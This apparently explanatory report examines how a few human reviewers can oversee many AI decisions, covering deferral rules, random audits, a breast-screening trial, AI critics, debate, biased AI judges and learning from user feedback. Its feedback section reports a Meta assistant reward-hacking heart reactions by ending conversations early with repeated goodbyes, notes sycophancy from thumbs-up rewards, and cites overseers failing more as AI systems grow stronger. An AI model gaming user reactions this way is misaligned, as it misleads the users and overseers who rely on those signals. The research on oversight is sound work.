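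The tests gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts, so people still handled most of them. An insurer that lets its AI decide 95% of claims would gain less from matching claims to handlers and more from choosing the right claims to review.

DeCCaF trains its classifier on all cases, including those it will probably defer. Some other methods let the classifier specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues think specialising is risky because the classifier would be weakest on the cases it would have to take over if analysts were unavailable. If half of the insurer's reviewers had flu, an AI trained this way might have to decide difficult claims it had never learned to handle.

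### When there is already a queue

DeCCaF assumes that the day's cases and the analysts' capacity are known in advance. On a social media platform, posts arrive continuously and a harmful post does damage while it waits for review. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or about four million posts per reviewer each month.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes how platforms typically use two fixed thresholds. The AI removes posts it rates as clearly harmful, keeps those it rates as clearly harmless and sends the rest to human reviewers. Fixed thresholds create long queues on busy days, and on quiet days they leave reviewers idle while the AI makes mistakes the reviewers could have caught. They can also miss a group of posts that are harmless on average but include a few very harmful ones.

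Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that decides whether a human should review each new post. It estimates how much harm to expect, over the time the post stays relevant, if the AI takes the better option of keeping or removing it. It also estimates how much a review would delay other posts, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. The algorithm adds the post to the review queue only if the expected harm, after weighting, exceeds the loss from delay.

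They prove a limit on how far this algorithm can fall behind a benchmark with the same review capacity. For a fixed number of post types, the limit grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays relevant, so making that time 100 times longer raises the limit only about tenfold. Relying entirely on the AI or entirely on people can produce losses that grow in proportion to that time. In simulations, the algorithm did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

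Saketos and colleagues published a related method in October 2026 for language models that answer questions. It sends an answer to an expert when the expected cost of an error exceeds the added cost of deferral, which includes the expert's fee and the extra waiting that the case is expected to cause later. As the queue grows, an answer must be more likely to be wrong to justify deferring it. Using this method, the insurer might send a claim with a 10% chance of error to a human reviewer first thing in the morning but leave a similar one to the AI when 300 files are waiting.

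Their algorithm, KL-PBD, uses the experts' completed reviews to learn how accurate the AI is at each confidence level, rather than trusting the AI's stated confidence. The tests assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review and 0.03 to each round of waiting. An expert had a 35% chance of finishing a review in each round. With these figures, sending an expert an answer that has more than about a 69% chance of being right never reduces the expected penalty, even if the review queue is empty.

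Learning helped more when the AI's confidence scores were more misleading. Over 100,000 medical questions, a method that assumed the scores were accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as KL-PBD+, the best-performing version of the algorithm. On the mathematics problems, where the scores were more informative, the simple method was competitive with standard KL-PBD. Taking the queue into account made no difference when experts could review every deferred question before the next arrived.

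Both studies assume that a reviewer always finds the right answer. Saketos and colleagues used real questions but simulated the experts and their queue, and the AI's accuracy at each confidence level never changed. If reviewers miss 40% of errors, as the insurer's do, a review prevents less harm than these models assume, and the AI should defer fewer cases. The studies are good evidence that a deferral rule should respond to the queue, but they don't show how much a real review team would gain.

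### Confident errors that nobody reviews

In the insurer's ranking, the top 500 claims contain 100 of the errors, and the 9,500 claims that the AI decides alone contain the other 100. If the AI is 99% confident that the kitchen leak was slow, and is wrong, no reviewer sees the claim and the insurer learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals. The insurer establishes the right answer only for claims it has chosen to review, which is known as the selective-label problem. If engineers retrain the AI on those claims alone, they may improve it on cases it was already unsure about without correcting its confident mistakes.

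A deferral system can create this problem for itself. Suppose the first few reviews of claims with 90% confidence all happen to find that the AI was right. The system then overestimates the AI's accuracy at that level and stops sending such claims to reviewers, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues observed this failure in a version of their algorithm that relied on average accuracy so far. KL-PBD instead uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, which is low when there are few reviews, so it keeps deferring until it has enough evidence. Lykouris and Weng reserve one place in the review queue for posts whose labels would most improve later decisions.

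These methods stop checking a group of cases once the AI looks reliable enough on them. This works if the AI's accuracy stays the same, but the insurer may update its AI, or a new type of pipe may start to fail in ways that the AI mistakes for slow leaks. The insurer therefore needs to review some claims at random, including those the AI is most confident about.

Suppose the insurer uses 50 of its 500 daily reviews to check a random sample of the 9,500 claims that the AI would otherwise decide alone. After 20 days, it will have checked 1,000 claims and should have found about 10 errors. If it finds exactly 10, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 50 to 175 unseen errors a day. The interval is wide, but without random reviews the insurer would have no direct estimate.

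This also takes 50 reviews away from claims near the bottom of the top 500. Those claims would contain fewer than 10 errors if the ranking works, so the insurer would lose fewer than six corrections a day. Auditors have to be more thorough than ordinary reviewers, because someone who catches only 60% would find about six of the 10 errors and make the AI look better than it is. Auditors could spend longer on each claim and decide it without seeing the AI's proposal.

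The insurer can audit expensive claims more often than cheap ones, as long as it gives every claim some chance of selection and records that chance. The sample can't represent claims that could never be selected. If the insurer audits one in ten fire claims and one in a hundred phone claims, each audited fire claim represents ten fire claims and each audited phone claim represents a hundred.

Random assignment also allows reviewers to be compared fairly. Alves and colleagues warn that a system like DeCCaF might give the best analyst the hardest cases, which would lower that analyst's measured performance. They suggest periodically giving every analyst some randomly selected cases, which would also provide data for retraining as people's behaviour changes.

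### How Swedish breast screening divided the work

The MASAI trial tested a simple form of AI triage on real patients, and AI support raised cancer detection and reduced radiologists' workload. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in the AI group. An AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

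Radiologists could see the risk score from the start of the reading, but they switched on the AI's marks on the image only at the end. The AI determined how much human attention each woman received, but it never cleared anyone by itself.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
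| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Both groups had almost the same number of false alarms. The trial can't separate the effect of triage from that of the marks and flags. Since triage on its own mostly removes a second reading, the extra cancers were probably detected because of the marks and flags.

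Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported that the rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the result met their standard for being no worse, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

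The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Screening found 76 more cancers with the AI, while the rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the trial doesn't show how many of those would have caused harm. However, many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

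This is much stronger evidence than simulations, because real radiologists read mammograms from more than 100,000 women. But the trial used one AI system and one manufacturer's mammography machines, and its 16 radiologists knew which group each examination belonged to. It also provides little evidence about letting an AI decide low-risk cases alone, as the insurer does, because a human read even the lowest-scoring mammograms.

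That reader matters because the AI's score misses many interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used Norwegian screening data to evaluate the version of the AI used in MASAI. That version gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two. Some may not have been visible at screening, so a second reader wouldn't necessarily have found them.

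The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because patients eventually became ill and a cancer registry recorded their diagnoses, whatever score the AI had given them. The insurer has no such registry, so if a claimant accepts a wrongful refusal and pays for the floor herself, the insurer will record the decision as correct unless her claim is in the random sample.

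## Can AI help a few experts check more than they could alone?

Sending reviewers the right cases doesn't help if they can't tell whether the AI's answer is correct. GPQA, a set of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, shows how this can happen. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% of the questions correctly, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. The strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, but by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%.

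These scores aren't perfectly comparable, and answering exam questions is only a small part of a scientist's work. But suppose one of these experts had to mark the leading model's answers without an answer key. If her mistakes and the model's were unrelated, then when they disagreed and one of them was right, it would be the model about nine times out of ten. Overruling the model every time she disagreed would therefore make the final answers less accurate.

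Researchers working on "scalable oversight" look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the systems do better than their supervisors. Most of these methods use AI to help with checking.

### What the expert still does

In AI critique, a model looks for flaws in an output and an expert decides which are real. At the insurer, the model might show the reviewer the sentence in the plumber's note that contradicts the proposed refusal. She would still have to judge whether the joint failed overnight, but she wouldn't have to find the note at the back of the file.

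In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and try to expose weaknesses in each other's case, and a human judge decides which is right. One might argue that the kitchen leak was slow and the other that the pipe burst. The judge has to follow the arguments but not come up with them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

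In rubric grading, experts write down what a good output must contain, and a model grades every output against that list. The insurer's rubric could require each refusal letter to include the policy clause, the facts behind the decision and instructions for appealing. The experts then read only a sample of the letters to check the model's grades, so nobody corrects its mistakes on the rest.

### Critics find real flaws and invent others

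In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, an early critic, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. According to the summary of results in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A more thorough critic also reported more problems that didn't exist.

Newer AI critics can find a large share of planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistaken criticisms an expert would have to read and reject.

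In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how often critics are wrong by asking 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct and clearly stated, compared with 92.3% of those from the best-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79.1% of those from the worst-rated. Two other AI models scored between 81% and 84%.

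GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported in 60.0% of cases, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI models' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms. They consider this a stricter test for the AI, but the limit may also have kept out weaker points.

An expert using such a critic would have to reject about one criticism in seven, and judging criticisms takes time. The scientists spent 469 hours on 109 sets of ratings, a little over four hours per set.

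There is less evidence that critics improve the final decision. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, a study of 91 prescribing-error scenarios, pharmacists with an AI checker were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone on errors that could cause serious harm. But the cases were written vignettes, and even with the checker, the pharmacists' overall accuracy was only 61%.

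The largest test took place at Penda Health, a group of primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians there make the decisions, and an AI critiques those decisions by reading each note in the background and showing a green, yellow or red alert. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which covered 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

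A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients did better. It assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the AI and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). According to epocrates, reviewers who didn't know which group a note came from judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better in the AI group. The AI therefore seems to have improved the clinicians' decisions, but treatment failures were too rare for the trial to show whether patients benefited modestly or not at all.

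Clinicians also accepted bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluated the tool's use at Penda's clinics in 2024. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 records found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 such recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 records, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version.

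### Evidence without a verdict

People may rely less blindly on an AI's advice if they see its evidence but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted sources, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual people working without it judged 75.1% correctly.

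The researchers kept the AI's verdict where it was confident and gave people the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Combining the two raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

Other groups then judged the difficult sentences with different parts of the AI's work on screen. When individuals saw only search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and it didn't fall where the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where the AI was right but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. These effects cancelled out, so the fuller display brought no significant gain.

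When people saw only the evidence and their majority vote was used, the combined system judged 91.3% of all sentences correctly. This is one of the few results in which people and an AI together did better than either alone. It suggests that the insurer should show a reviewer the plumber's sentence without the AI's proposal to refuse.

After more practice, individuals reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set without help, and the evidence no longer made them more accurate on the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse. These individuals were paid online participants rather than professional fact-checkers, so experts might gain even less.

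The reported figures also imply that about 125 of the combined system's 167 remaining errors were in sentences where the AI was confident, which nobody checked.

### Two models argue before a judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the mixed results of early debate experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help judges. In 2023, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that without such hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

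Two recent experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. These are the shares of correct judgements before and after the AI's arguments:

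| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

A single adviser can easily mislead someone who was right, while a debate at least presents the other side. When people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had the correct answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49.3% still had it afterwards.

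But the judges were still often wrong. Carro and colleagues measured 57.6% accuracy, which is a large improvement from a poor start but still low, since guessing between two statements would give 50%. Judges in the other experiment did better, perhaps partly because the debaters could cite reference sources.

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, combining several judges' votes helped more than having the judges discuss the case, which did not improve accuracy. Votes weighted by each judge's confidence were right 65.3% of the time after a debate. Judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements.

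An adviser that is wrong half the time also poorly represents an AI that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 192 people each got four difficult questions and were told the model was correct most of the time. It was right on three of the four. After questioning it, people were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Seeing arguments for both answers first helped them when the model was wrong but did not significantly improve accuracy overall. The model was GPT-3.5, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

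The insurer would have the same problem if it held a debate on every claim. Its AI decides 9,800 of the 10,000 claims correctly, so in nearly every debate one model would make the best possible case for changing a correct decision. Debate makes more sense for the claims where the AI's confidence is lowest.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would make debates cheap, but it doesn't work reliably. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Stronger debaters may make the problem worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's success rate fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

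### Why AI judges go wrong

An AI judge is a model that grades or compares outputs, as in rubric grading or the automated check on Claude Code's commands. Researchers have found that such judges tend to prefer longer answers, so an insurer that selects letters by an AI judge's score might get longer letters that explain no more. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that changing the order of two answers can also change which one a judge prefers.

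AI judges can also favour text from their own model or model family. This bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own answer when that answer is better. To account for this, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares each judge's preferences with those of human raters and six control judges. Most judges favoured responses from their own model or model family more than the human raters and control judges did.

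A rubric doesn't remove this bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues, who found that judges favoured models from their own family even when grading by a rubric. If the same model writes and grades the insurer's letters, the grades will probably be too high.

Using a judge from another company may reduce that bias, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 30% of the inadequate letters. Only 9% will get past both judges if their misses are unrelated, but 30% still will if they miss the same letters.

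Real AI judges seem to fall somewhere in between. Litvak's systems caught many more errors together than any one did alone. But when Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different AI reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Agreement between AI judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people.

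A judge can also make a false criticism sound convincing. Kim and colleagues found that the AI reviewers made most of their incorrect criticisms because they didn't know a subfield's methods, lost track of long documents, or treated minor issues as serious. A claims handler who reads that a letter "omits the applicable exclusion" might send it back without noticing that the exclusion is on page two. The risk would grow if training rewarded models for persuading their evaluators.

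Experts who check an AI judge's grades can miss many of its mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They also mostly kept their own ratings after seeing the AI's, revising 21% where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

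### Correcting 10,000 grades with 200 expert checks

An AI judge can still be useful if experts measure its mistakes. Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, too many to label by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 to decide whether the criticisms in each pair were similar. They then measured its error rates on 164 pairs that people had labelled and used those rates to correct the totals. This correction matters most when the thing being counted is rare. At the measured error rates, if the judge called 5% of pairs similar, the true share would be only about 2%.

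Another method, prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023), combines AI grades for a large set with expert labels for a small random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the sample corrects the AI grader's average bias, so researchers don't need to model its different kinds of error.

Suppose the insurer wants to know how many of its 10,000 decision letters explain the decision adequately. An AI judge passes 92% of them. Experts check a random 200 and find that the AI wrongly passed 10 and wrongly failed none. Let f be 1 if the AI passes a letter and 0 if it fails it, and let y be the expert's verdict on the same scale. The corrected estimate is:

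estimate = average of f over all N letters − average of (f − y) over the n checked letters

Here that is 92% − 10/200 = 87%. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(variance of (f − y)/n + variance of f/N)

With these numbers, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0475/200 + 0.0736/10,000), or about 3 percentage points. If the AI also passed 92% of the sample, the experts passed 174 of the 200 letters. Their labels alone would then give the same 87% estimate, but with a margin of about 5 points.

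The margin is smaller because the AI and the experts agree on 190 of the 200 letters, so the difference between their verdicts varies much less than the verdicts themselves. The experts would have to read about 460 letters to get the same margin without the AI. The margin is approximate because the sample contains only ten errors. Using Wilson's method for the error rate gives a range of about 83% to 89%.

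A poor AI judge can make the estimate less precise. If the AI passed 92% of letters at random, the margin would be about 6 points, wider than with the experts' labels alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the AI's grades less weight when they are less informative.

The experts must also choose their sample at random, as the insurer does when it audits claims that the AI decides alone. Most work on applying the method to AI judges assumes that earlier results don't influence which cases people label, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Some newer versions of the method relax this assumption.

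The result is an estimate for the whole set. The insurer would know that the AI had wrongly passed about 500 letters, but not which ones. To help the claimants who received them, the insurer would have to improve the judge or have people read more letters.

### When the experts are wrong too

Prediction-powered inference treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, so it can't correct errors that both the AI and the experts miss. Suppose 600 of the letters give a clear explanation based on a false fact, like the slow leak in the letter about the kitchen floor. The AI passes them, and so do experts who read only the letters. If an adequate explanation has to be true, the real share of adequate letters is 81%, but the estimate stays at about 87%. If the experts checked 2,000 letters instead of 200, the margin of error would shrink to about 1 point, but the estimate would still be too high.

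Asking two experts to label each letter would reveal some of their mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, two scientists who rated the same criticism disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct. But a second label won't reveal a mistake that both experts make.

On questions like those in GPQA, correcting a model with expert labels could make the estimate worse, because the experts would mark many of the model's right answers as errors. The insurer can avoid some of these mistakes by giving its experts the whole claim file and enough time to read it, since the plumber's note settles what happened to the floor. For a new scientific claim, there may be no comparable evidence until someone runs the experiment.

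## How does user feedback change an AI system?

The insurer can afford only a few hundred expert checks a day, but claimants react to its decisions all day. Some press a rating button, and many more give feedback without intending to, by writing back or not challenging a refusal.

### What each signal records

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down, or stars | A user's overall judgement of one output | Whether the decision, the wording or the delay earned the rating |
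| Emoji reaction | A feeling about a message | Whether the message was correct |
| Edit | The words a user changed in a draft | Whether the user read the rest |
| Accepted suggestion | That a user kept what the AI proposed | Whether the user checked it |
| Continued use | A further message, or a return the next day | Whether the user was pleased or still stuck |
| Correction in conversation | What the user thinks is wrong, sometimes with the right answer | Whether the user is right |
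| Complaint or appeal | A reason for disputing the decision, often with new facts | What people who stayed silent would have reported |

The most informative signals are usually the rarest. An insurance appeal may include the plumber's note, but few people file one. Data on continued use covers every user, but its meaning depends on the product. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe building Meta's AI characters for social chat, where they treated a reply within ten minutes as a sign of an engaging conversation. In insurance, a reply that quick probably means the claimant has a problem.

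Engineers can test whether a feedback signal correlates with an outcome they care about. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for Meta's AI assistant. When the share of heart reactions on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. But people who like the assistant may both leave hearts and come back, so getting more hearts from them would not necessarily make more users return.

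### From one star to a new model

The woman with the ruined kitchen floor gave her refusal letter one star. To affect later claims, her rating has to pass through several steps:

1. **Logging.** The insurer stores the rating together with the claim file, the letter and the version of the AI that wrote it. Han and colleagues stored up to ten turns of conversation with each reaction.
2. **Filtering.** Engineers remove personal data and keep any one group from dominating. Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicates and let no single AI character supply more than 3% of the conversations. The insurer could limit claims from one storm in the same way.
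3. **Training.** Engineers either train a reward model to predict ratings or tune the language model on the ratings directly.
4. **Evaluation.** The new model answers stored prompts that engineers kept out of training, and people, reward models and safety tests score the answers.
5. **Test release.** Some users get the new model while a comparable group keeps the old one. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version to 10% of users and compared their behaviour over a week.

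Her star rating can lose its meaning at any of these steps. If the log leaves out the claim file, for example, nobody can later tell whether she objected to the decision or to the tone of the letter.

### Learning from single ratings

Claimants normally see only one letter, so the insurer can't use their feedback for direct preference optimization (DPO). This method, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), tunes a language model without a separate reward model, but it needs pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. *KTO* (2024), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single outputs labelled good or bad. The insurer might count four or five stars as good and one or two as bad.

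Training reduces a number called the loss. *SLIME* (2026) writes KTO's loss for an output y to a prompt x as follows, with slightly different symbols:

good output: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

bad output: λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

where r = log(π_new(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

- π_new(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes this output, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model does. So r is positive if training has made the output more likely.
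- z₀ is a baseline for how far the new model has drifted from the original overall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the expected KL divergence, which is the average of r over the new model's own outputs.
- σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β controls how sharply the loss responds to a change in r.
- λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad outputs count.

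Suppose β and λ_U are 1 and z₀ stays at 0. At the start of training, both models are equally likely to write the one-star letter, so r is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Halving the letter's probability lowers the loss to 0.33, and halving it again lowers the loss to 0.2. Each halving reduces the loss by less than the one before, so training pushes less and less on a letter it has already made unlikely.

The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Engineers can imitate this by making λ_U larger than λ_D. They can also adjust the two weights to compensate when one label is much rarer. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of their good examples, leaving one for every ten bad ones, a small model trained with KTO could still match or beat one trained with DPO.

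Reward models can also learn from ratings of single answers. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired answers and deleted one answer from each pair. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs, and the gap narrowed with more data.

The loss doesn't include the reason for a user's rating, so a one-star rating counts the same against a correct refusal as against a wrong one. This is a bigger problem than the lack of paired comparisons, which is fairly minor.

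### Why honest ratings can mislead

Suppose 800 of 1,000 claimants are satisfied. Satisfied people rarely rate a letter, and 1% of them respond, which gives 8 good ratings. Of the 200 dissatisfied claimants, 8% respond, which gives 16 bad ones. The insurer's dashboard shows 8 good ratings out of 24, or 33% approval, when the true figure is 80%, even though every rating is honest.

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the error. With 100,000 claimants and the same response rates, measured approval would still be 33%, and the insurer would be more confident in this wrong figure.

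Changes in approval over time are more useful, but only if response rates hold steady. If the number of satisfied claimants rises to 900, there will be 9 good ratings and 8 bad ones, and approval will be 53%. This correctly shows an improvement, but makes it look twice as large as it is. If the insurer instead moves the rating button to the page that confirms a payment, the response rate among satisfied claimants might double to 2%. Approval would then rise from 33% to 50%, even though the number of satisfied claimants hadn't changed.

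If the insurer knew the response rates, it could correct the distortion by counting each good rating as 100 people and each bad one as 12.5, which recovers the 800 and the 200. To learn the rates, it would have to phone a random sample of claimants and keep calling until nearly all of them answered. Even then, it would not know how many decisions were right, because the ratings measure only how satisfied claimants were.

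### Who appeals

Appeals have the same weakness. The best figures come from American health insurance, though they cover all refusals, not just automated ones. Patients with plans from the Affordable Care Act marketplaces appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of those appeals.

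The share of appeals that succeed can differ greatly from the share of all refusals that were wrong, because wrongly refused claimants may be more likely to appeal. Suppose the invented insurer refuses 10,000 claims in a week and 500 of those refusals are mistakes. If 6% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 0.6% of the rightly refused ones do, the insurer receives 87 appeals and reverses 30. That also gives an appeal rate below 1% and a reversal rate of about a third, although only 5% of the refusals were wrong. If everyone were equally likely to appeal, the same reversal rate would mean about 3,400 mistakes.

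Some people are more likely than others to appeal a denied insurance claim. PBS's *Health insurance claim denials are on the rise* notes that an appeal can take hours, and that many people lack the knowledge or stamina to file one unless the bill is especially large or the treatment obviously lifesaving. An AI retrained on appeals would therefore learn most about expensive claims from persistent people. Small claims from people who read the language poorly would hardly appear in the data, even if the AI often got them wrong.

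Reversal rates also vary with the type of claim and the scheme. Healthcare Dive reports on a study of about 51,000 New York cases in which appeals overturned more than 78% of refusals of home healthcare, but a smaller majority of refusals of prescription drugs and dental work. IntuitionLabs' *AI prior authorization appeals templates*, a vendor's page, reports that 11.5% of refusals in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public scheme for older people, were appealed in 2024, and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded.

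AI could change who appeals an insurer's refusal. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* predicts that generative AI could make it easier to appeal by drafting appeals from medical records. More patients who were wrongly refused would then get their money. But the number of appeals would rise even if insurers' decisions stayed the same, so an insurer that used that number to track its AI's errors would have to restart its comparison. The paper also notes that there is no public data on whether AI makes insurance decisions better or worse.

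### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues trained a Meta assistant on what users liked and then tested it on the public. To measure what users liked, they used the heart reaction, which users can leave by holding a finger on a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had one, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart.

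They then trained three versions of a language model. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
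| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The training increased hearts by 28%, which is far too large a rise to be due to chance. The absolute increase was modest, with roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The model's tone became bubblier, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

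The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the language model began to end conversations before users had finished. In one exchange, the version with the highest weight answered a user's gibberish with one farewell after another. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

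Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight and considered that version a healthy balance, although its share of messages with "bye" still nearly tripled. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, but they did not test this. They also did not report whether users of the trained versions were better informed or more likely to return.

### Why another Meta team stopped short of direct reward

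Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters. They trained reward models on several user signals, including hearts, thumbs and continued conversation, and concluded, for four reasons, that these were unsuitable for direct optimisation in reinforcement learning.

Feedback often comes late, because users tend to give the thumbs-up to a concrete answer and not to the clarifying question that led to it. The reward model therefore scores long answers above useful questions. At the insurer, a letter asking for the plumber's report would get fewer stars than the payment it made possible.

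Thumbs-up ratings cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and good wishes are common. Rewarding a model for these ratings encourages sycophancy, which Nie and colleagues compare to the problem OpenAI had with its April 2025 GPT-4o update to ChatGPT.

The share of good ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict ratings fairly well from the type of conversation, without assessing the quality of the answer. An insurer's reward model could likewise predict ratings from whether a letter grants or refuses payment.

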